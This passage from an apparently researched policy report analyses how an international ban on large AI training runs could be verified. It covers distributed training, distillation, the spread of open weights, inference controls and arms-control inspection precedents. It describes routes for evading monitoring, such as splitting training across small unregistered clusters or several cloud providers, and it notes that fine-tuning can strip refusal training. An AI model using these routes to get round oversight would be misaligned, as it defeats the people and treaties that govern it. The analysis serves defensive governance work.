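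The calculation assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, but they often help small runs less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern methods with the LSTM, the network design that the transformer replaced. At the performance level of a transformer trained with a tiny 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements tested together raised compute efficiency only 7.9-fold. The gains were far greater at the scale of leading models. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues likewise found no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models match much larger ones.

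This is a good reason to doubt the table's last column, but a weaker reason to doubt the column for 16 H100s. In a year, 16 H100s can do about two thirds of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The table also assumes that research continues at its past pace, although a treaty might restrict it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under the draft treaty. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about 9.6 years instead of 3.6 to close the gap. The 50% is a guess, but the difference shows how much a compute threshold depends on research restrictions, which are hard to verify.

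Other omissions make the table too optimistic. A violator could run the cluster for longer than a year, hide a bigger one, or build on an existing model instead of training from scratch. Faster chips don't change the result, because the treaty counts H100-equivalents, so they only make a permitted cluster smaller and cheaper.

### Who reaches a new capability first

Falling compute requirements help the largest developers as well as everyone else. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance as it gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate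 that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years.

As compute requirements fall, the same budget buys a better model (the performance effect). A company that spends 100 times as much as its rivals can therefore stay ahead of them while they catch up with its old models. Large developers have also increased their spending faster than others and kept their best methods private. OpenAI described the architecture of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

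Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually be the first to discover dangerous abilities. Governments could then watch a few companies closely and prepare before the abilities spread. If the leader uses 100 times as much compute as the next group and compute requirements fall threefold a year, the next group takes 4.2 years to catch up with the leader's present models. It takes 2.6 years if requirements fall sixfold a year, and 1.1 years if they fall sixtyfold.

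That time is valuable if defenders can use it. In computer security, a company with a stronger model could find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Biology may be different. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. If a model above some level lets a small group cause a catastrophe, someone else having a better model doesn't help much. The risk then depends on how many people can reach that level, and that number grows every year.

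The leader's advantage also shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve results and smaller developers can match the leader.

An agreed ban would weaken the argument further, because companies in compliant countries could no longer turn better methods into stronger models, while violators would still benefit from cheaper training. Compliant countries would keep their existing models and far more chips to run them on. That might be enough to defend against a violator that had caught up, but perhaps not against one that had overtaken them.

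### Whether training compute measures danger

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari quotes both passages.

A model can be capable without using much training compute. The protein-structure program AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues, who warn that similar design tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in under five hours. Microsoft's Phi models matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters, and Kembery attributes this to training on textbook-style material. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it compute for longer when it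 answers, without adding much to its training compute. According to work that Ansari cites, lowering the compute threshold far enough to catch every risky small model would disrupt many harmless uses in universities and businesses.

One response to falling compute requirements is to use a compute threshold as a trigger for closer examination. Kembery points out that a regulator can use training compute to decide which models to evaluate before developers release or even finish them. An error then leads to an unnecessary test or a missed one. Lower thresholds for models trained on particular kinds of data also help. The now-rescinded US Executive Order 14110 required reports at 10^26 operations in general but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

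Compute predicts general ability fairly well among models that use similar methods. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues found that capability scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute raises scores by a similar amount. The relationship is less reliable across models from different years or built for different purposes, and most of Hooker's objection applies to those comparisons.

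Neither answer fully defends a compute-based ban, which would forbid some harmless large models and permit some dangerous small ones, with no further test to correct these mistakes. But tests of ability have a serious drawback, because developers have to train a model before anyone can test it, and by then someone could copy or steal it. Inspectors can measure compute during training, without seeing the model. Hooker's objection is therefore strong against a fixed threshold but weaker against using compute at all. Ansari concludes that thresholds need continual adjustment and, eventually, tests of what models can do.

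### How far compute caps would slow research

Governments could try to slow the fall in compute requirements by limiting the compute available for research, but Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. About half of the 36 methods that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, so a cap at that level would have ruled out only the other half. A cap on total operations at the amount that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have had much the same effect. These results probably overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers would adapt by planning smaller experiments, abandoning failures sooner or running their chips for longer.

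Some methods also matter much more than others, which an equal count hides. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the change from the LSTM to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Yet the transformer took very little compute to develop. If this account is right, a cap that blocked half of the methods could still have allowed most of the progress. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues gives the transformer a much smaller share, about 20%, so its importance is disputed.

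Compute caps may have more effect in future. If the compute needed to develop methods keeps growing as it has, the median method will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop in 2028, excluding those that need almost none. That is also the draft treaty's limit for a single training run. But Barnett's study covers only pre-training, and the experiments behind post-training methods may need less compute.

The same results suggest that US export controls won't do much to slow algorithmic research in rival countries, which probably have enough chips for it already.

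### Training one model at many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one data centre because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Each group of chips processes different training data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results before the next step. Standard links in modern data centres carry at least 400 billion bits a second, thousands of times more than an ordinary internet connection.

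Researchers have found three main ways to reduce this traffic. The first is to combine results less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Averaging every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by 99%. The second is to compress the changes before sending them. The third is to send one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training, so they don't have to wait.

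Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and their average can perform worse than any one of them. This drop in performance tends to grow with the number of sites, so a distributed run needs more chips in total than a run in one place.

Companies also have a legitimate reason to link sites, because a single location may not have enough electricity. Rahman describes a study of how one model could be trained across 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Inspectors could easily find sites of that size, but they would need to add up the compute of all those working on the same model. Small sites would be harder to find, because each may be below the size that owners have to register.

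When Rahman wrote in 2026, the largest published run using DiLoCo-type methods was Covenant-72B. Its participants trained a 72.7-billion-parameter model over the internet, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Earlier decentralised projects had reached about 10 billion parameters. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so the slow connections barely delayed them. The model matched the quality of Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023.

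Covenant-72B is still small compared with leading models. It took about an eightieth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and about half of what the draft treaty would allow. Its participants worked publicly and had no need to hide, so it is only weak evidence about what a secret project could do. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of this size could produce a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today in about 2.8 years, or in 1.7 years if the fall is sixfold.

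Rahman's simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could exceed the compute thresholds in current laws using only clusters too small to need registration. Training this way would be much less efficient, and the result relies on extrapolating far beyond any published experiment.

Some sceptics think this problem has no solution. Ansari cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic. Ansari takes the argument seriously and warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

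### Countermeasures against distributed training

Rahman rated six possible countermeasures. The ratings are judgements, and nobody has tested any of these measures against a real attempt.

| Countermeasure | Effectiveness against companies and other private groups | Effectiveness against governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
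| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A chip register works well against distributed training because a distributed run wastes so much compute. The violator needs more chips than a single large site would, so inspectors have a better chance of noticing that chips are missing. Another warning would be many chips that stopped responding to location checks at once. The main gap is old hardware, because developers can now combine different types of chip in one training run, and a violator could add unregistered older chips to newer ones.

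Memory limits would close a loophole in how laws and treaties define a cluster. Existing definitions count only processing speed, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a small cluster of them can hold a larger model. Rahman proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s, even if its speed is below the limit. Violators would have to train smaller models or split one model between sites, and both waste compute. Ordinary research workstations would stay well below the limit. Evasion would still be possible, but it would be more expensive and require more sites.

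More sites also mean more potential whistleblowers. A secret data centre might need only a small, carefully chosen team, while hundreds of small sites need many people to buy, install and repair the equipment. Whistleblowing is less helpful when a government runs the sites, because other countries can't easily get rewards to the staff or protect them.

A developer could also rent chips from several cloud companies so that none of them sees a run large enough to report. Bank customers do the same when they split a large deposit into small ones to avoid reporting. Ansari notes that split training runs are difficult to detect unless the cloud companies share information, which they may resist because it concerns their customers.

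If these measures were not enough, governments could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. It would also help only briefly. Lowering the limit from 16 H100s to four would cut the compute of the largest unmonitored cluster by a factor of four. Falling compute requirements would cancel out that cut in about 15 months if they fell threefold a year, or nine months if they fell sixfold.

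## Models that already exist

A ban on large training runs would stop developers from producing new models, but anyone with the weights of an existing model could still run it. Its owner could also keep improving it, often with far less compute than the original training took.

### Copying a model

A finished model's weights are files. Barnett puts the largest open-weight models at about 1 terabyte, which takes just over two hours to copy at one billion bits per second. Newer ones may be larger. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released them under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute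 them.

Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored have enough memory to hold a 1-terabyte model. Kimi K3 would not quite fit on them, but it would fit on six of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each and together would count as only about 15 H100s. A limit on speed alone would not cover such a cluster, but the memory limit that Rahman proposed against distributed training would.

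Copying a model, like copying a dataset, leaves the original in place, so inspectors would not find the kind of shortfall that stolen plutonium leaves. Each recipient also gets the whole model and can copy it again.

### Further training

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a developer can add to a finished model. It took its base model V3 and applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. On a 2024 American school mathematics contest, the resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 71.0%, up from 15.6% before this training. DeepSeek put the later training of R1-Zero and its successor R1 at about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. That is about 5% of the chip-hours it had spent on V3. At 40% utilisation, it comes to:

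147,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP

This is twice the draft treaty's limit for post-training but 2% of the EU's threshold. The true figure may be lower, because reinforcement learning often leaves chips idle.

Moonshot took the same route in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its much longer reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training to make the model less dangerous. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions, but still did better than Kimi K3. Nobody outside the company had verified the results. If they are correct, general improvements in coding increased the model's hacking ability even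 though Moonshot tried to limit it.

Further training can also remove a model's refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with the weights can often easily undo training that taught a model to decline harmful requests.

### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a stronger "parent". DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. The student scored 72.6% on the mathematics contest. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of the same size, that model scored 47.0%.

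A much smaller effort can also work. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the contest score from 26.7% to 50.0%. At 40% utilisation, the compute was:

16 × 1,560 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 10^19 FLOP

The draft treaty's post-training limit is 10,000 times higher. But the contest has only 30 questions, and a large gain in school mathematics doesn't show that a student model can acquire a dangerous ability with as little compute.

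A parent model's owner can make distillation harder but probably can't prevent it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, which leaves less to imitate. Anthropic limits customers to between 50 and 4,000 requests a minute, depending on their tier. At the top rate, a customer could send 800,000 requests in 200 minutes, although limits on the length of answers would slow collection.

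Nobody has established how much distillation contributed to leading open-weight models. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, may be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

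Distillation mainly spreads abilities that a parent model already has, so a limit that kept anyone from building a dangerous parent would also keep its abilities from spreading this way.

### More compute for each answer

A model can also do better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each contest question 64 times and took the most common answer, the model's score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. This needed no further training but took 64 times as much compute per question.

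A long task can still be cheap to run. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 only up to step 11 and then stalled, even with more tokens.

Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it computes for longer when it answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the amount of training compute that this extra computation can replace surely varies between tasks. For example, taking the most common answer from several attempts works well in mathematics, where correct attempts agree, but is less useful for planning an experiment.

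Current rules treat these three methods differently.

| Rule | Further training | Distillation | More compute at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Counted | Counts the student's training and the generation of private examples, but not the parent's training | Not counted |
| California SB 53, 10^26 operations | Counted | Counts the student's training | Not counted |
| Draft treaty, 10^24 FLOP | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | Counts the student's training | Allowed on existing models |

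Even the methods that count may have little effect on a model's legal status. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it adds more than a third of the original compute. An outside company that modified V3 as DeepSeek did would have added about 5%. In his earlier paper on hardware, Ansari writes that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent way to detect evasion through distillation or fine-tuning.

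### How far open-weight models trail

Even if a company keeps the weights of a dangerous model secret, others may soon release a similar one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Government testers have found somewhat longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from a public website, ran the model on its own cloud servers and found that it matched a closed model released six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch (*DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). AISI's tests covered only hacking.

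| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |

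Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Because public questions can leak into training data, public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are.

The lag could also grow. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest leading models.

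Even eight months is a short time to negotiate a treaty. New START took about a year to negotiate and another ten months to enter into force, even though it built on earlier treaties. If governments began talks only after a dangerous closed model appeared, an open-weight equivalent could be on thousands of computers before the talks ended.

Even a compute limit agreed in time to block a model might not stop other developers from later reaching similar capabilities with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored 148 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would have blocked GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, while a threshold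 of 10^24 would have blocked both.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

Governments that found a model too dangerous could agree to delete it. A comparable case is South Africa, which announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs. IAEA inspectors compared its remaining enriched uranium with the production records. The comparison wasn't exact, but the plant's capacity limited how much uranium South Africa could have produced.

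The number of copies of a model has no upper limit. Inspectors can check that an operator deleted the copies it declared by watching it wipe the drives, but they can't check that it declared every copy.

Training creates many copies of a model's weights, because developers run many instances side by side and regularly save the weights in case of a fault. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 chips, with each instance spread over 128 of them, so up to 128 instances ran at once. Barnett argues that even a tamper-proof log of the whole run wouldn't rule out a secret copy, because someone might reconstruct the weights from a chip's physical emissions, such as its power use. The developer's own staff would find this much easier than an outsider. Someone could also have taken a copy before monitoring began.

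Barnett therefore calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even a government that has deleted every copy can't prove it, so its rival has a reason to keep a copy.

### Barnett's case for acting before training

Barnett concludes from this that governments have to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. Once such a model exists, they can't be sure it has been deleted, so they have to control who runs it. A few chips are enough to run it, so they would have to find and monitor far smaller clusters than a limit on training requires. He rates developing such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

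How hard it is to control an existing model depends on who has its weights. If only the developer has them, Barnett proposes at least monitoring the model's inference and watching for theft. If a small group has them, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further but could not verify that they had succeeded. If the developer has published the weights and the model runs on an unmonitored cluster, preventing its use may be impossible.

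Barnett defines dangerous models broadly. They include models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build one that does (for example by automating AI research), and models that someone could modify into either. This breadth is reasonable because further training and distillation are inexpensive, so a harmless model may be only a short training run away from a harmful one. But it also makes the rule hard to apply. Barnett concedes that nobody knows, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do, and he recommends acting early for that reason. Governments that followed his advice would almost certainly forbid some models that would have been safe.

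The argument is also of little use if a dangerous model already exists. As a fallback, Barnett proposes monitoring inference for forbidden work or letting chips run only approved models, using checks like those described earlier for declared sites. He expects this to cost far more than preventing the training.

### Controlling inference in large data centres

A cheaper alternative is to control inference only in large data centres, where most AI chips are. Whether that is enough depends on how much inference a harmful project needs. At the rate assumed earlier, 2,000 tokens a second per chip, a project using a trillion tokens a day would need about 5,800 chips. Automated AI research might work at that scale, though nobody has measured how much inference it needs.

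Other harms require much less compute. At the same rate, 16 chips could process the tokens for about 27 of AISI's longest simulated attacks every day. The chips would draw roughly 16 kilowatts, as much as 13 American homes. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents whose owners Epoch AI could not identify would be enough for 210,000 clusters of this size.

Inside large data centres, many of the tools already exist. Ansari rated 20 measures for governing inference and found that 15 of them rest on features that major AI or cloud companies already sell or use. These are some examples from his list:

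| Measure | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Records how much each request uses, including hidden reasoning | In use |
| Customer identity and request logs | Link each request to an account | In use |
| Rate limits | Cap how much a customer can use | In use |
| Output filters | Block forbidden answers | In use |
| Off switch | Suspends a model or customer | In use |
| Attestation from a protected area of the chip | Shows which model produced an answer | About two to three years away |
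| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prove the computation without revealing the model | Needs research |
| Energy metering for each request | Shows unusual use | Speculative |

"In use" means only that a company already offers the underlying feature, which may not be strong enough for a treaty. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second reviewer rated seven of the measures, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two.

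These measures work best when the company running the model wants to comply and a customer misbehaves. Ansari found none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state would write its own logs, set the filters and control the off switch. Between rival governments, these measures would therefore need the same outside inspection as limits on training.

Another gap is that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model. Controls outside the model, such as account checks and rate limits, can still work, but only while the user stays on the company's platform, and someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model elsewhere. Monitoring every request would also intrude on customers' privacy much more than monitoring a training run would.

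Inference controls are most useful for a closed model whose weights haven't leaked. A government could order the developer to withdraw the model or limit how customers use it, and could check the few data centres that run it. This would reduce misuse while governments negotiated, but would not prove to a rival that no secret copy was in use.

Such controls would apply more widely if dangerous models needed hundreds of chips to run. The largest open-weight models are growing and so need more chips, but distillation produces smaller models that need fewer. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model fits on a single H100.

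## What governments would have to accept

Most of the checks described so far work only if the government under inspection cooperates. It would have to let foreign inspectors count its chips, enter its data centres and question its researchers. It might refuse even if it meant to keep the agreement, because the inspectors could also learn things unrelated to the limit.

### How inspections can endanger a state

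*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the risks of inspection help explain why governments seldom agree to limit weapons, even when doing so would save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a government can prove that it is complying by opening its territory to its rival. But inspectors who search a military base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it.

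Inspections under an agreement to limit AI development have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much, the two sides can't make a deal.

Coe and Vaynman state the first requirement as a formula. Leaving out their discount for future gains, a government has no reason to cheat if:

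[p + q(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and q is the chance that the rival detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the cheat loses when the agreement collapses, G is what it gains from success, and c is the cost of the programme. If p is 5%, S is 1 and c is 0.05, the rival needs at least a 16% chance of detection in each period when G is 5, and at least 42% when G is 10.

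These numbers are only an illustration, but AI is probably a hard case for two reasons. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage would value success very highly. As the compute needed falls, a secret programme also becomes more likely to succeed. Both are reasons for closer inspection, which makes the second requirement harder to meet.

How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which might require them to visit many military bases. Inspections also reveal more about a closed state than about one with a free press and civilian-owned facilities. By this reasoning, visits to data centres would reveal more about China than about the United States, although American companies have more commercial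 secrets to lose.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses.

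The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the problem look common but doesn't show that it was the main cause of every failure. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a magazine about military strategy, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, rather than figures from technical experts.

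Suppose instruments had left 50 tremors a year unexplained. If inspectors had picked sites at random, they would have had a 6% chance of reaching any particular one with three visits, and 14% with seven. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would have improved those odds. More visits would have too, but each one also gave spies another opportunity.

Besides the gap between three and seven, the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections, and both countries went on testing underground until the early 1990s.

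Governments could make a similar compromise on AI by limiting only what each side can see for itself. Such an agreement would cover very large data centres that nobody is hiding, but not smaller or concealed sites, which a violator would use instead.

### The inspections that the superpowers accepted

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually let each other's inspectors in. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, allowed a dozen kinds of inspection. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that deeply distrustful rivals can accept intrusive checks.

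The INF talks succeeded after an earlier round had failed. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a change in how dangerous the two sides thought inspections would be. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic change, such as a new leader, can also make agreements possible. That explanation also fits the INF talks, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds.

The negotiators also found ways to hide what inspectors didn't need to see. When START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host country could cover the warheads so that inspectors could see how many there were without learning their design.

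The nuclear precedent has limits. When each side has thousands of warheads, a few hidden ones change little, so inspections don't have to catch every violation. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a limit of zero, because one successful secret project could defeat its purpose.

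Access can also end when relations worsen. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

### What inspectors could learn from a data centre

A data centre is easier to find than a biological laboratory, but it can mix civilian and secret work in much the same way. The War on the Rocks article lists what an inspector might learn while checking the size of a training run:

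- how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power;
- where its bottlenecks are;
- which sites do national security work;
- how a leading AI company organises its research.

The article proposes that inspectors use only methods that separate evidence of compliance from other information, and that the host be able to check what they collected and kept. The hashes and trusted computers described earlier are attempts to do this. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing state or company secrets. According to the War on the Rocks article, whether such a separation would hold against a hostile government is conjecture.

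Records that look harmless on their own may reveal sensitive information when an analyst combines them. A list of which chips were running each day could show how often a company starts new experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. AI is improving this kind of analysis, and a rival can store the records until it has better tools, so a government would have to consider what its rival might learn from them years later.

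### Four designs compared

The proposals differ widely in what governments would have to give up. The table compares three bans with a weaker agreement, set out in War on the Rocks, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs without limiting them. The assessments of assurance are based on the strengths and weaknesses of each verification method.

| Design | What it forbids | Whom inspectors would check | Assurance it could give |
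|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research that would weaken the limit | Chip factories, clusters above 16 H100s, researchers | The most, if major powers join and hidden sites stay small |
| *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues | Superintelligence and the largest training runs; smaller ones need a licence | Licensed developers, mainly through national regulators | Depends on how far rivals trust each other's regulators |
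| "Pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training runs above a cap | Chip makers, sellers and owners, with some limits built into the chips | Strong for new chips if the limits resist tampering, weaker for old ones |
| Declaration agreement in War on the Rocks | Large training runs that nobody has declared | AI companies, cloud companies and operators of large clusters | Warning of a rival's progress, but no restraint |

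Scher and colleagues would build their treaty around a coalition led by the United States and China. People could keep using today's AI systems, but governments would have to move all larger clusters into monitored data centres. The treaty is the most intrusive of the four because it also covers research. If its supporters are right that better algorithms would make the limit ineffective unless research is covered, a less intrusive ban might not last.

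Miotti and colleagues rely on independent national regulators with the power to stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. *Local detours on a narrow path* objects that Chinese regulators often lack the independence to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It suggests aiming for competence and openness instead, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA inspects alongside Chinese agencies. That is a useful precedent for access to declared civilian sites but offers little guidance on military ones.

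Al Ramiah and colleagues would build part of the enforcement into the hardware, for example through limits on computation and licences that expire. This could reduce the need for visits, but governments would have to depend on chips that a foreign company designed and a foreign government might be able to switch off.

Under the declaration agreement, a joint technical secretariat would compare data centre records with chip inventories and ask for access if the two didn't match. Each government would get warning of the other's progress and could avoid expensive emergency responses to rumours, but both would remain free to build more dangerous systems.

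Even this limited agreement requires both sides to value warning. The War on the Rocks article concedes that a country expecting a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to reveal it. The agreement would also need help from other countries that host chips or cloud services. Its main attraction may be as a first step, since Barnett notes that much the same monitoring could be used to slow, steer or stop AI development.

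### Cooperation without limits

Some experts would start with a looser arrangement than any of these designs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the United States and China share limited information about new threats and compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control.

Sharing test methods reveals much less than opening data centres, so it largely avoids the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. It could also improve each country's own regulation. But neither government would learn whether the other was limiting its AI development, so this approach suits risks that both already want to reduce. It doesn't help if one of them would develop a dangerous system whenever it thought the other might.

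Others doubt that talks with Beijing will achieve much. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarises the critics' case that China has a history of deception in arms control and would use a dialogue to complain about export controls. It adds that the only earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, and that diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. But it notes that AI has advanced rapidly since then.

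### How much time governments have

Harack and colleagues expect checks on data centres to take a few years of serious effort, but they think some agreements need only existing hardware. They are less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive fields such as weapons, where political obstacles are severe.

Barnett worries that governments won't keep the option to limit AI development for that long. He sorts the ways of losing it by how hard they are to reverse. Leaders who refuse inspections can change their minds, but better algorithms and dangerous models are almost impossible to reverse. He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he mainly argues for caution.

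The two positions are compatible, but together they leave little time. Suppose governments spend five years building the equipment without restricting research, and compute requirements fall threefold a year:

10^25 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would then take 16 H100s about ten weeks at 40% utilisation. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since better methods often help small training runs less than large ones. The equipment would still be useful against newer models that needed more compute.

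Barnett therefore recommends steps that don't commit anyone to a ban, such as locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated and exchanging information about large data centres. These would leave governments able to choose a ban later. They also impose burdens, some of which fall on governments' own people.

### Objections at home

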